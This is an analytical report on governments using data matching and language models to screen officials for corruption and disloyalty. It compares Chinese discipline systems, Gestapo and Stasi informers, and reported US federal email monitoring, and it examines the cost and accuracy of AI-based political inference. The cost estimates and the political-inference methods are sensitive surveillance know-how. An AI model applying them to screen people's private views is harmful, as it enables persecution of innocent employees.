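Similar systems have since spread widely. Zhejiang's, which dates from 2021, links 153 systems and 6.4 billion records. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 serious alerts. Officials had confirmed 73% of these, or about 145,000, leaving over 50,000 unconfirmed. They passed on only 59,000 as leads for the discipline commissions. Many of the other confirmed alerts may have been clerical errors or overpayments that an office could correct itself, but someone had to decide which alerts to pursue.

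Data matching can therefore make selective enforcement easier. In the imaginary province, suppose the commission at first has evidence against only 5% of the rule-breakers, or 400 people, 40 of them in the rival group. If matching raises the share to 60%, it has evidence against 4,800 people, including 480 in the rival group. It can still handle only 300 cases, but all 300 can now be against the secretary's rivals. A system that opened a case after every confirmed alert would remove this choice, and even honest local leaders would have a reason to dislike it.

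### Where language models come in

Chinese officials have been enthusiastic about AI in general and more careful about large language models. In his work report, Li calls for algorithms to help assess leads, question suspects and review cases, and for strict approval rules for collecting and searching data. Those rules would answer part of the objection to Zero Trust. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes tools like DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, as leading the effort.

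Language models probably play a limited role in detecting corruption. In June 2026, according to Ma, the central commission said that work on a language model for discipline inspection should advance "prudently". Ma reports that the models mostly give staff guidance and help them draft documents, while detection still relies mainly on rules written by people. Zhejiang, for example, turned the methods from more than 1,000 past cases into some 300 rules. One of its systems rescanned old tender data and produced an AI report that flagged the winning bidder's unusually high score. Investigators then checked the case themselves and found that an official, Feng Jiang, had taken bribes.

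Ma thinks the authorities avoid the label "AI anti-corruption" because the law requires an accountable person to open a case and decide the punishment. This requirement guards against mistakes by the software but not against selective enforcement, because the accountable person still chooses whom to pursue.

The party's personnel departments are also making officials' files searchable. Gansu province has converted the résumés of all officials from deputy county level upwards into structured data, according to 中国新闻周刊's *1200卷干部档案，有200多条问题* (2026). Such data would help catch forged diplomas, but it would also let a leader list everyone who had once worked under a fallen rival, much as Lorentzen and Lu did by hand.

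### What a charge of disloyalty adds

Party announcements often accuse a fallen official of disloyalty as well as bribery. Sometimes the alleged disloyalty is little more than lying to party investigators, but Li's report treats disloyalty as a separate category of offence. It describes upholding the authority of the leadership around Xi as the most fundamental political discipline, and promises to clear out "two-faced people" whose words and actions differ. The offences it lists also include forming cliques and following the party's theories only when convenient.

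The party calls the most serious combination of the two charges "political corruption". In *The Rise and Fall of Ruling Oligarchs*, Zhu (2022) applies the term to leaders who used their power to gain great wealth and then had to defend both. In their cases, the two charges describe one pattern of behaviour, because a network built on bribes can also protect its members from the leadership.

For other officials, a loyalty charge mainly widens the choice of targets. In the imaginary province, 2,000 officials had broken no rule, so the secretary could not truthfully charge them with corruption. The secretary could still accuse them of forming a clique, perhaps with no more evidence than dinners with the wrong people. Disloyalty to the party is not a crime, so prosecutors still need a charge such as bribery to take a case to court, but the party can expel a member without one. The charge of being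 two-faced is especially hard to answer, because a two-faced official would also have praised the leadership in every speech.

Databases are much better at detecting duplicate payments than divided loyalties, but one city has begun to automate part of the search for disloyalty too. Its system combines about 57,000 records from 27 offices to monitor the "political ecology" of party committees, or roughly the health of their internal political life. It generates an index, a profile of each committee's main problems and graded warnings, according to 中国纪检监察报's *科技赋能政治监督* (2026). The system scores committees rather than individuals, though a low score presumably draws inspectors' attention to a committee's leaders.

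## Informers, denunciation and AI reading of officials' messages

Records seldom show what an official thinks of the government. Officials tend to reveal that over lunch or in a corridor, and the government learns of it only if someone present reports it. Some of those who report are denouncers, who go to the authorities unasked and often only once, and others are informers, who have an arrangement with the police and report regularly. Twentieth-century police states used both, in very different proportions.

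### Denunciations to the Gestapo

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's political police, had fewer staff than its reputation suggests. In 1937 its Würzburg office had 22 officials for all of Lower Franconia, a region of about 840,000 people. Würzburg's case files are among the few that survived the war, and the historian Robert Gellately used them for *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990). He sampled 175 files on people suspected of sexual relationships or friendships with Jews. In 57% of them, the case began with a report from a member of the public.

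That share probably overstates denouncers' role in the Gestapo's work as a whole, because the police could hardly discover a friendship without a neighbour's help. In a broader sample of 825 files from Düsseldorf, Reinhard Mann traced 26% to reports from the public and 15% to observations by the Gestapo and its agents. Most of the others came from interrogations, other authorities or Nazi organisations. Mann attributed 37% of the public's reports to private quarrels and 24% to political conviction, and could find no motive for the rest.

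Eric Johnson found in *Nazi Terror* (1999) that the Gestapo pursued Communists and Jews on its own initiative, using paid informers and violent interrogations. He and other later historians corrected the impression that it mostly waited for the public to come forward. The Gestapo often let off ordinary Germans denounced for a joke or a grumble. A small office could cope with a large region partly because it didn't take every accusation seriously.

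Officials were easy targets for denunciation. A law of April 1933 let the government dismiss civil servants whose past political activity cast doubt on their support for the new Nazi state, and colleagues who wanted their jobs had an obvious reason to supply evidence.

### Denunciations and quotas in the Soviet Union

In the Soviet Union, party members had a duty to report enemies, and in 1937 and 1938 reporting others also became a way to protect oneself. Wendy Goldman's *Inventing the Enemy* (2011), a study of Moscow factories, describes how party members reported their own links to arrested colleagues and relatives, because hiding such a link could get them expelled. Each report could name more people, who then had reason to write their own. Sheila Fitzpatrick, who studied denunciation letters from the 1930s, found that some writers wanted a neighbour's room in a shared flat. In January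 1938 the party's Central Committee complained about careerists who sought promotion by getting other members expelled.

The secret police, the NKVD, also worked to quotas. Order No. 00447 of July 1937 gave each region a number of people to shoot and a number to send to camps, about 269,000 in all, and regional chiefs asked for more. By the time the operation ended in November 1938, the authorities had sentenced about 767,000 people under this order alone, roughly half of them to death. The quotas gave investigators little reason to consider evidence that a suspect was innocent. Besides denunciations, investigators took many names from card files the police already kept on former kulaks (better-off peasants), ex-convicts and others, as Paul Hagenloh describes in *Stalin's Police* (2009), and from prisoners they forced to name accomplices.

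### The Stasi's staff and informers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied much more on informers it had chosen and could direct. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 of the country's 16.4 million people. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimated that it also had about 189,000 informers. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk later argued that the number was about 109,000, partly because the higher figure includes people who only lent the Stasi a room for secret meetings.

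Running informers took the Stasi a lot of work. An officer had to choose a candidate, investigate and recruit them, meet them regularly in secret, write up what they said and compare it with other reports. The Stasi also read letters. Its postal department had roughly 2,000 staff, who opened about 90,000 letters a day.

### The argument that AI removes the bottleneck

The argument that AI makes mass loyalty screening practical has four steps:

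1. Earlier purges could go only as far as the supply of informers, and of staff to read and check their reports, allowed.
2. Officials now write down much of what they once said aloud, in emails and chats that their employer stores.
3. A large language model can read all of it at a price any government can afford.
4. A government can therefore find its disloyal officials without informers.

History only partly supports the claim that a lack of information limited earlier purges. The Stasi needed an enormous staff to learn what it wanted to know. But the Gestapo had more accusations than it cared to pursue, and the NKVD hardly checked the accusations it acted on. The US Justice Department needed only its own case records to find the prosecutors it dismissed in 2025. A ruler who doesn't mind removing innocent people needs little information. AI matters more to a government that wants to be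 selective, perhaps because it needs most of its officials or because a court will examine its reasons.

The claim about written messages is stronger, because officials write a great deal on government accounts, and the government can search old messages for things that nobody thought dangerous when they were written. An official who mocked a politician in a work chat in 2019 could not have known that the politician would be running the ministry in 2026. An informer recruited in 2026 would probably never hear about the joke. But one part of a government can't always obtain another's messages, and officials who expect a search can switch to private phones or stop writing.

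### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a ministry has 100,000 officials, and each writes 40 emails and chat messages a day, averaging 100 words, on 230 days a year. Each official would write 920,000 words a year, and the ministry as a whole would produce 92 billion. That is about 120 billion tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when they sell access to language models. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

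Suppose also that the model reads each official's messages one day at a time. This makes 23 million batches, each with 500 tokens of instructions and a 50-token verdict. In late 2025 a mid-range model cost roughly $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. At those prices, reading a year of messages would cost the ministry about $137,000, or $1.37 per official. The cheapest commercial models cost about a tenth as much and the most capable about five times as much, so the total could range from about $14,000 to $690,000. Prices for a given level of ability had been falling for years, so the same job probably costs less by the end of 2026.

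The table compares this with human labour, assuming that an employee costs $50,000 a year, works 1,700 hours and reads 250 words a minute.

| Task, for 100,000 officials over one year | People needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads every message | A few technicians | $137,000, plus their pay |
| People read every message | 3,600 | $180 million |
| People check one message in 1,000 for five minutes each | 45 | $2.3 million |
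| Surveillance at the Stasi's 1989 ratios | 555 full-time staff and 660 to 1,150 informers | $28 million, plus the informers |

The comparison with the Stasi overstates the model's advantage, because the Stasi's staff also spied abroad, guarded leaders and ran prisons. Even so, reading the messages is clearly no longer the obstacle. The imaginary ministry's officials write 4 million messages a day, more than 40 times the number of letters the Stasi's postal department opened in a day.

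Having people check the flagged messages now costs more than having a model read them all. If the model flagged just one message in a thousand, the average official would still have nine flagged messages a year, and checking those would cost about 16 times as much as the model's reading of everything. A government could skip the checking, much as the NKVD did, but then any message flagged by mistake could lead to a dismissal.

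The estimate also leaves out the work of obtaining the messages. An agency would have to collect them from different systems, match accounts to people and give the model access without exposing secrets. These tasks may well cost more than having the model read the messages, particularly if several agencies have to cooperate.

### What informers know that messages don't show

The last step of the argument, that a government could do without informers, is the weakest. Much of what a ruler fears from officials never reaches a work account. Two directors who want to stall a programme will probably make that agreement in person. An informer might be in the room or hear about it later from one of them.

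Informers also know the context. If an official writes, "We should slow this down until the lawyers have looked at it," a colleague may know whether the programme has a real legal problem or the official has used the same excuse against every policy of the new government. The model can use only the words of the message, unless someone has written the background down elsewhere. Sarcasm is hard to detect for the same reason, since "another brilliant decision from the minister" could come from an admirer or an enemy.

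An informer can also investigate people's intentions. The Stasi could tell an informer to befriend somebody, ask a question or suggest a risky plan, and report the reaction. A model that searches old messages can use only what people wrote for other reasons. A government could have a workplace chatbot ask officials leading questions, though this is conjecture, and few officials would reveal a plot to it.

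On the other hand, using a model might reduce one of the worst distortions of denunciation, which is that people accuse colleagues out of a grudge or to get their flats. But the people who write the model's instructions have rivals and careers of their own, which could influence what they write. Ranked scores would also make quotas easier to fill. An NKVD chief who was short of his quota had to find more people to arrest, while an official with a ranked list would only have to lower the threshold.

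AI could also make denunciation more useful to a government. China's discipline commissions receive millions of petitions and reports a year, and a language model could sort them and compare each accusation with the accused person's messages. But it could also help someone with a grudge write twenty convincing letters in different styles.

Governments still ask officials to report one another. In January 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies a template email that gave employees ten days to report any contract or job description that somebody had altered to disguise a link to diversity programmes. Employees who knew of such changes and did not report them risked punishment. The email was meant to find hidden programmes, not to test loyalty, but it shows why a government still wants human sources. When people have changed wording to hide something, a colleague who remembers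 the original is often the most useful witness.

### The mass emails of 2025

In January 2025 new leaders at OPM took four days to build a system for emailing the entire federal workforce. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) describes an improvised operation in which staff exported names and addresses from a personnel database and emailed the file to one expert, who added it to a script. The same expert's workstation ran scripts to "analyze responses". This confirms that software processed employees' replies, but the audit does not specify whether that software used AI.

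WIRED magazine reported in May 2025, citing internal materials it had seen, that staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) working at OPM had used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to sort replies to the "Fork in the Road" resignation offer. This is only a press report, though it rests on documents and fits what the auditors found. The use of AI was also modest, since employees accepted the offer by replying with the word "resign" and the model mainly had to separate acceptances from other replies.

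The "five things" emails came closer to screening. Starting on February 22, 2025, OPM asked employees to send about five bullet points each week on what they had done. Musk wrote that he would treat silence as a resignation, but OPM told agencies that replying was voluntary. Three sources told NBC News that a language model would assess from the replies whether each person's job was mission-critical, according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*.

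OPM's director, Scott Kupor, later confirmed a small part of this. When an interviewer asked him in July whether AI had analysed the replies, he called the use "very light" and "probably some summarization activity", according to FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*. Kupor had taken office only that month, so he may not have known what DOGE did in February. He also said that OPM had forwarded replies to agencies that wanted them, and those agencies could have run their own analysis. The claim that a model judged whose job was necessary has been reported but not confirmed, and no public evidence links a dismissal to such a judgement.

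The replies would have been poor evidence anyway. The Justice Department told its staff they did not have to answer, and the State Department, the Defense Department and the FBI told theirs not to. NBC Bay Area reported that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent employees sample responses, so an AI system might have compared versions of the same text. Employees also knew they were writing to defend their jobs, so few would have criticised the president in their five bullet points.

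### What inspectors and courts have established

During a demonstration of the email system for the inspector general's staff, an OPM official repeatedly interrupted and prevented the expert from answering questions. Another official interrupted the second attempt. OPM answered none of the auditors' eight written requests on time and did not fully answer six of them. It attributed some of the delays to new staff and a change in the type of review.

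OPM shut the system down in August 2025, after the auditors sent it a draft of their findings. OPM's chief information officer wrote that he would authorise the disposal of all copies of the system's records. If OPM disposed of them, the best evidence of how it analysed the replies may be gone, although some replies should survive in the files of supervisors and other agencies.

The September 2025 audit was interim, and a final report was supposed to follow. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) does not list one among the information security audits the office issued between October 2025 and March 2026. Inspectors general across the government have had fewer people to do such work. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight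 reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026).

Lawsuits have revealed little about AI. Employees sued in January 2025 because OPM had launched the email system without a privacy assessment. Judge Randolph Moss declined to block it and pointed out that they were trying to protect "their work email addresses", not tax records or medical files, according to Reason's *In DOGE Lawsuit, Judge Declines To Block White House Emailing Federal Employees*. OPM produced an assessment after the suit began, and FedScoop reported that it described the replies as voluntary. A later version warned that the consequences of not replying "will vary depending on the particular email at issue", as FedScoop also reported. (In a separate suit, unions represented by EFF, a digital rights group, are challenging OPM's disclosure of personnel data to DOGE.)

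### Reports of searches for hostile messages

The most serious allegation concerns the EPA. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers there that DOGE was using AI to monitor Microsoft Teams and other software. According to two sources, the system would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, and DOGE wanted to find people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. If true, this was loyalty screening by AI in the full sense.

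Reuters could not confirm that the system was in use. Its sources were describing what appointees had told managers, so their accounts could be accurate even if the appointees were exaggerating to frighten staff. The Guardian and Crooked Media then published a joint investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen employees at six agencies. Crooked Media's *What A Day* reports that an EPA employee similarly said managers had told staff to be careful in private messages and virtual meetings. This supports the claim that managers issued warnings, but it is weaker evidence that the software existed, since all the warnings may have come from the same few appointees.

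The EPA's denials are narrow. It told Reuters that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", but did not directly say whether it was using AI to watch employees. It told the other reporters that it was "not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings, or calendar entries", which does not cover emails or chats. The White House went further and said that none of the joint investigation was true. Several employees reported the monitoring, but nobody has produced a document that settles whether it happened.

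The evidence from other departments is thinner. A senior official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned employees by email that somebody was secretly recording virtual meetings, and that anyone unhappy with Trump's decisions should be careful about saying so. The department didn't reply to the reporters' request for comment. The email suggests a political motive, but secret recording is not evidence that AI searched the recordings for dissent. According to Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes many of the administration's policies, IT staff at the State Department said that computers there had keystroke-recording software, and colleagues expected the results to go into AI tools. The department denied that it monitored anyone "for loyalty or other ridiculous purposes".

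EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, has requested the records from the EPA, Veterans Affairs and DOGE. Democracy Forward sent dozens of requests to more than ten agencies, asking for the instructions given to any AI system used in personnel matters and for its outputs. Those instructions would be the best evidence of what any such system was meant to detect. Democracy Forward says on its page about the requests that it is still waiting for a meaningful response.

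As of early December 2026, no court or inspector general appears to have found that a US agency used AI to search employees' messages for disloyalty. If an agency did, few records may remain, because DOGE staff reportedly used Signal, where messages can be set to disappear.

### The intelligence director's group

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, set up the Director's Initiatives Group in 2025. Her office's page, *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, lists "rooting out deep-seeded politicization" among the group's tasks.

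The Washington Post reported that July that the group had asked the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies for large quantities of internal emails and chat logs. It planned to use AI to look for employees who opposed the administration's agenda, according to Marcus's summary, *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails*. The effort had not succeeded by then. A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report and said her team was ending the politicisation of intelligence. If the report is accurate, the obstacle was access to the messages, which the cost estimate above assumes. Intelligence agencies also have a good reason to refuse, because a single collection of all their internal messages would be very valuable to a foreign spy.

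Six House Democrats asked the acting inspector general of Gabbard's office to investigate. *Reps. Lofgren, Raskin, & Dem Colleagues Demand Answers* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) includes their 13 questions, including whether the group had obtained any messages and whether anyone had faced discipline because of its work. Congress later required a classified report on the group's leadership, staffing and hiring, but Gabbard's office missed the January 2026 deadline.

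Gabbard closed the group soon afterwards and said it had always been temporary. Two sources told Reuters that mistakes had contributed to the decision (*Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, 2026). They said the group had wrongly linked a federal security worker to the pipe bombs planted in Washington on the eve of the January 6 attack. Gabbard's office denied any mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. By the office's account, the accusation came from a person and AI played no part in it. Senator Mark Warner said he suspected a "witch hunt" for disloyal officers but cited no specific evidence.

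### Lawful monitoring for insider threats

The US government monitors its own staff, and much of this is legal and has little to do with politics. After an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to set up programmes against insider threats. These are people who might use their authorised access to steal secrets, commit sabotage or hurt people. Standards issued in 2012 require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks. The software can record keystrokes, capture screens and track copied files, and users have to acknowledge that they are being monitored. Obama's order bars the programmes from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing.

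Employees have limited privacy on work devices. Just Security advises federal workers that an employer may be able to read the text messages on a work phone and track its location. Monitoring software on a State Department computer is therefore weak evidence of loyalty screening.

A security search and a loyalty search differ in what the government looks for. An analyst who copies 5,000 files on a subject outside their job should trigger an alert whatever their politics. A search for insults to the president would flag an analyst who has never mishandled a document and miss a spy who praises the president. But both searches can use the same stored messages. An office using a language model could switch from the first to the second by rewriting the instruction, and employees would still see the same notice on their screens.

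Government Executive's *US spy chief probing classified chat rooms to pursue leakers* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that it would examine chats on a top-secret network, both to find leakers and to identify discussions it considered obscene or unprofessional. Looking for leakers is ordinary counterintelligence, but deciding which discussions are unprofessional depends much more on the searcher's opinions.

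The month before, Gabbard had said she was firing more than 100 intelligence officers from 15 agencies over chats on the same network about sexual topics and gender transition surgery. These are the largest documented dismissals of US officials over their messages in this period. Nobody has reported that AI found the chats. The conservative magazine City Journal made them public, and presumably got the logs from somebody with access to the network.

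## How accurately loyalty can be inferred from digital traces

A government that searches its officials' messages for disloyalty must first define it. Disloyalty could mean having voted for the other party, criticising the leader, or being willing to disobey an order or join a plot. These traits are only weakly related, and a plotter has good reason to praise the leader in writing.

Nearly all the published evidence concerns party or ideology, because only party preference has many good labelled examples. People register with parties, answer surveys and state their politics on their profiles. Researchers need labels even with a large language model, to measure how often its answers are right. Written criticism is fairly easy to label, though people will disagree about some jokes. The known examples of disobedience are only officials who got caught, and quiet obstruction often looks like ordinary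 delay. Plots are so rare that most examples would be people whom some regime accused, truthfully or not.

### Likes and faces

The best-known early study is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person. A Like is a click that shows approval of a page or post. Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the study's model had an 85% chance of telling which was which (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.85). Guessing would give 50%. A personnel office has a harder task, because it must judge officials one at a time, without knowing how many are disloyal.

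Only 9,752 of the volunteers had political labels, which came from their own profiles, so the study tested the model on people who had already stated their politics.

Faces were less informative. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, ran an open-source algorithm on photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site. Given pairs of one liberal and one conservative, it correctly identified which was which 72% of the time (its AUC), or 69% when both people were of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Human judges manage about 55%. But the sample left out about half of the dating site's users, who had called themselves centrists, picked a label such as libertarian, or said they didn't know.

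*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023), a follow-up study of 591 people, used laboratory photographs that controlled for expression, grooming and head angle. The algorithm's predictions correlated with people's political views at 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in those views, and human raters did about as well. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* argues that even this correlation may come from how people held their heads, since the algorithm relied on the parts of the face whose proportions change most when a head tilts forward. Either way, a ministry would learn almost nothing about its staff's politics from their identity photographs.

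### What language models infer from text

Text is more revealing. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on two groups of Americans: 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a Republican or a Democratic forum. The researchers excluded comments posted in those two forums, gave the model one text at a time, and asked it to infer the writer's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

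The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that rewards finding each party's members without mislabelling the other's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.65 for Debate.org and 0.62 for Reddit. The researchers then pooled each person's texts on supposedly non-political subjects and counted only the answers in which the model was most confident. The scores rose to 0.69 for Debate.org and 0.80 for Reddit. Texts about religion were nearly as revealing as texts about politics, while those about sport and music were much less so. Words such as "Tesla" and "boomer" raised the model's confidence.

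This ability is real, and the model had no training on these users. Some of the "non-political" debates were about abortion or the minimum wage, but the results held up when the researchers filtered out explicitly political content. The model's most confident answers scored above 0.8, and its least confident ones were no better than guesses. A careful government could use the confidence levels to discard the weak answers, but an office with a quota to fill might act on them anyway.

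Language models do better on attributes that people mention in passing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), GPT-4 inferred traits such as location, age and sex from Reddit posts with 85.5% accuracy, though it was less accurate on harder cases. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that was 84.6% accurate on one dataset and 86.7% accurate on another, which consisted of synthetic posts. The system also cited specific posts for over 98% of its inferences. Removing those posts reduced its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, which suggests that it mostly did rely on the posts it cited. A reviewer could use such citations to check an accusation. However, although a post about a commute can reveal where someone lives, there may be no comparable post that shows whether an official would obey an unwelcome order.

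Scores of this kind can also make a model look more capable than it is. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) points out that most evaluations count an inference as right or wrong without separating coarse guesses from precise ones. A personnel office would need precise inferences, because knowing that an official leans left doesn't show whether the official leaks information.

Other digital traces have given mixed results. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, had a model infer the traits of 891 Australian volunteers from the Facebook advertisements they had seen. It inferred their party preference better than estimates from census data, and it cost 223 times less than human raters. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data*, tracked the browsing and phone use of about 2,000 Germans for four months around an election and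 found that these records "do not predict (self-reported) voting well". *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data* (2024) also reports limited success, using more than 19 million website visits by 1,003 Germans. Neither German study tested a modern language model, but a list of visited websites may not contain enough information to infer a person's politics.

### From outspoken users to cautious officials

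Most of these studies tested people who had chosen to reveal their politics. To measure how much this matters, Cohen and Ruths applied the same kind of classifier to three groups of American Twitter users in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013). It correctly classified 91% of politicians, 84% of people who named their politics in their profiles, and 68% of people who sometimes discussed politics but never declared a side. Classifiers trained on one group also did badly on the others, because the groups used different language.

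Even the third group was unusually easy to classify. The researchers paid people to label each user by reading up to ten of the user's political tweets, and kept only users on whom at least three of five readers agreed. About 3% of the 10,000 ordinary users they started with made it into the group. Cohen and Ruths considered it virtually impossible to get good labels for people who never mention politics, so nobody knows how well a classifier would do on them.

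Later work has the same limitation. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Labels*, noted that prediction had succeeded only in separating publicly declared liberals from declared conservatives, and used surveys to include moderates. Lee and colleagues warn that the users they studied were more willing than average to signal their alignment. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Party Prediction for Twitter*, point out that researchers seem to choose their models arbitrarily, even though a model's accuracy can significantly change their conclusions.

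Unlike Debate.org users, career officials at work write about matters such as procurement deadlines, in the ministry's house style, to colleagues of all parties, and on a system their employer can search. They may also be hiding their political views on purpose. Newer models can probably extract more from such text than GPT-4o could, but no model can recover a view that left no trace in the writing. Officials who talk freely about politics are the easiest to classify, but they may well be less dangerous to a ruler than those who keep quiet.

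### From accuracy to the share of correct accusations

Even if a government had a test that worked on its own officials, how far it could trust a flag would depend on three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of officials who are disloyal. The test's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of disloyal officials it flags, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of loyal officials it does not flag.

Out of all officials, a share *s* × *p* are disloyal and flagged. Another share, (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*), are loyal but flagged anyway, and these are the false positives. Dividing the first group by everyone flagged gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are disloyal:

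PPV = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged official is disloyal. Suppose a ministry has 100,000 officials, 2% of them disloyal, and uses a test that correctly identifies 90% of disloyal officials and 90% of loyal ones. The test flags 1,800 of the 2,000 disloyal officials and 9,800 of the 98,000 loyal ones. Only 15.5% of the 11,600 flagged officials are disloyal, even though the test is right about 90% of all officials.

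| Disloyal share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Disloyal officials flagged | Loyal officials flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 90% | 99% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 77% | 77% | 1,540 | 22,540 | 6% |

Raising specificity to 99% greatly reduces the share of flagged officials who are innocent, because nearly everyone tested is loyal. That share also falls if 10% of officials are disloyal, but without the higher specificity, half of those flagged are still innocent.

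The last row is closer to what researchers have achieved. If the scores of loyal and disloyal officials follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 85%, like that of the Likes study, allows a test with about 77% sensitivity and 77% specificity. A ministry using it would flag almost a quarter of its staff, and about one in sixteen of those flagged would be disloyal. These figures assume that the test detects disloyalty as well as the Likes model detected party affiliation.

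Even a test that identified party support perfectly could flag mostly loyal officials. Suppose half of the ministry's officials support the opposition and all 2,000 disloyal officials are among them. The test would flag 50,000 people, of whom 4% are disloyal. A government could make every flag correct by defining support for the opposition as disloyalty, but it would then be dismissing 48,000 people who were doing their jobs.

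### The polygraph calculation

The US government has faced this problem before. The Department of Energy screened its employees for spies using polygraphs (lie detectors), which record heart rate and other signs of stress during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated how well such screening could work in a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies.

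The calculation assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, a measure of the same kind as the AUC. This favoured the polygraph, because the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies. With the threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 employees would fail, and 1,598 of them would be innocent. Raising the threshold would cut the failures to 41, but 8 of the 10 spies would then pass. No threshold gives a good result, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

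Disloyal officials are presumably more common than spies, so a loyalty test would produce fewer false alarms for each correct detection. But loyalty screening shares the polygraph's other problems, and some are worse. Polygraph research mostly tested whether people were lying about a specific event, such as a mock theft. Screeners have to ask general questions, and an employee may honestly not know whether a careless remark at a conference counts as revealing secrets. A question about loyalty is even vaguer. People can also learn to beat a polygraph, and the council worried most about those with the strongest motive to do so. A ruler would have to worry about real plotters for the same reason.

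The council concluded that polygraph screening wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on, and that a failed test should at most lead to further investigation. It thought screening might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions. Those benefits come from people's belief in the test, so a government could get them from an inaccurate one. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Concentrating testing on the most sensitive posts reduces the number of innocent people who fail and leaves more time to investigate each of them, though it doesn't make the test more accurate.

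### Why adding more data may not help

Screeners might try to combine many weak signs of disloyalty. Suppose 60% of disloyal officials and 20% of loyal ones read a certain opposition newspaper. Because reading it is three times as common among the disloyal, learning that an official reads it triples the odds that the official is disloyal. In a ministry where 2% are disloyal, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 3 to 49 for a reader, a probability of about 6%.

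Two more signs of the same strength would raise the odds to 27 to 49, a probability of 36%, and a fourth would raise the probability to 62%. With enough such signs, a government could become quite sure. But multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that among loyal officials, and separately among disloyal ones, having one sign makes the others no more likely.

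Real signs often share a cause. An official may read the newspaper, belong to a certain union and use a certain bank because a spouse works for the union, which offers its members a subscription and an account. The three signs then provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays near 6%, but a program that treats them as independent will calculate 36%. Turkey's FETÖ-Meter, which added up points for unions, donations and relatives, had no visible correction for this.

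Kosinski and colleagues found that each additional Like improved their predictions less than the one before. On Debate.org, pooling a person's non-political texts raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.62 to 0.69, partly because the average user had written only about six texts. More messages from one person won't correct a mistake that the model makes about that person every time. If it misclassifies an official's dry humour as contempt, it may label a hundred messages contemptuous, and a reviewer may count each one as separate evidence.

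A second test is most useful when it draws on evidence the first did not use. If the ministry gave its 11,600 suspects another test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, 2,600 people would fail both, and 62% of them would be disloyal. Doctors often screen patients this way, using a cheap test first and a better one for those who test positive. The National Research Council thought combined tests would probably improve the detection of deception, but found no serious research on them. A second language model reading the same messages would be a poor choice, because both models could misread the same jokes. An interview with someone who was in the room would be better but would cost much more.

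Treating suspects' associates as suspects makes the list less accurate. Suppose the ministry doubles its list of 11,600 suspects by adding a different close colleague of each one. The first test missed only 200 disloyal officials. Even if all 200 were among the colleagues, more than 98% of the people added would be innocent, and the share of correct names on the list would fall from 15.5% to 8.6%. Suspicion of relatives, which counted toward FETÖ-Meter scores, has the same problem.

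Arrest by category can be just as inaccurate. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) records that when the secret police in the Soviet region of Perm carried out an operation against ethnic Germans, only 390 of the 4,142 people they arrested were German.

### Whether a purger minds removing innocent people

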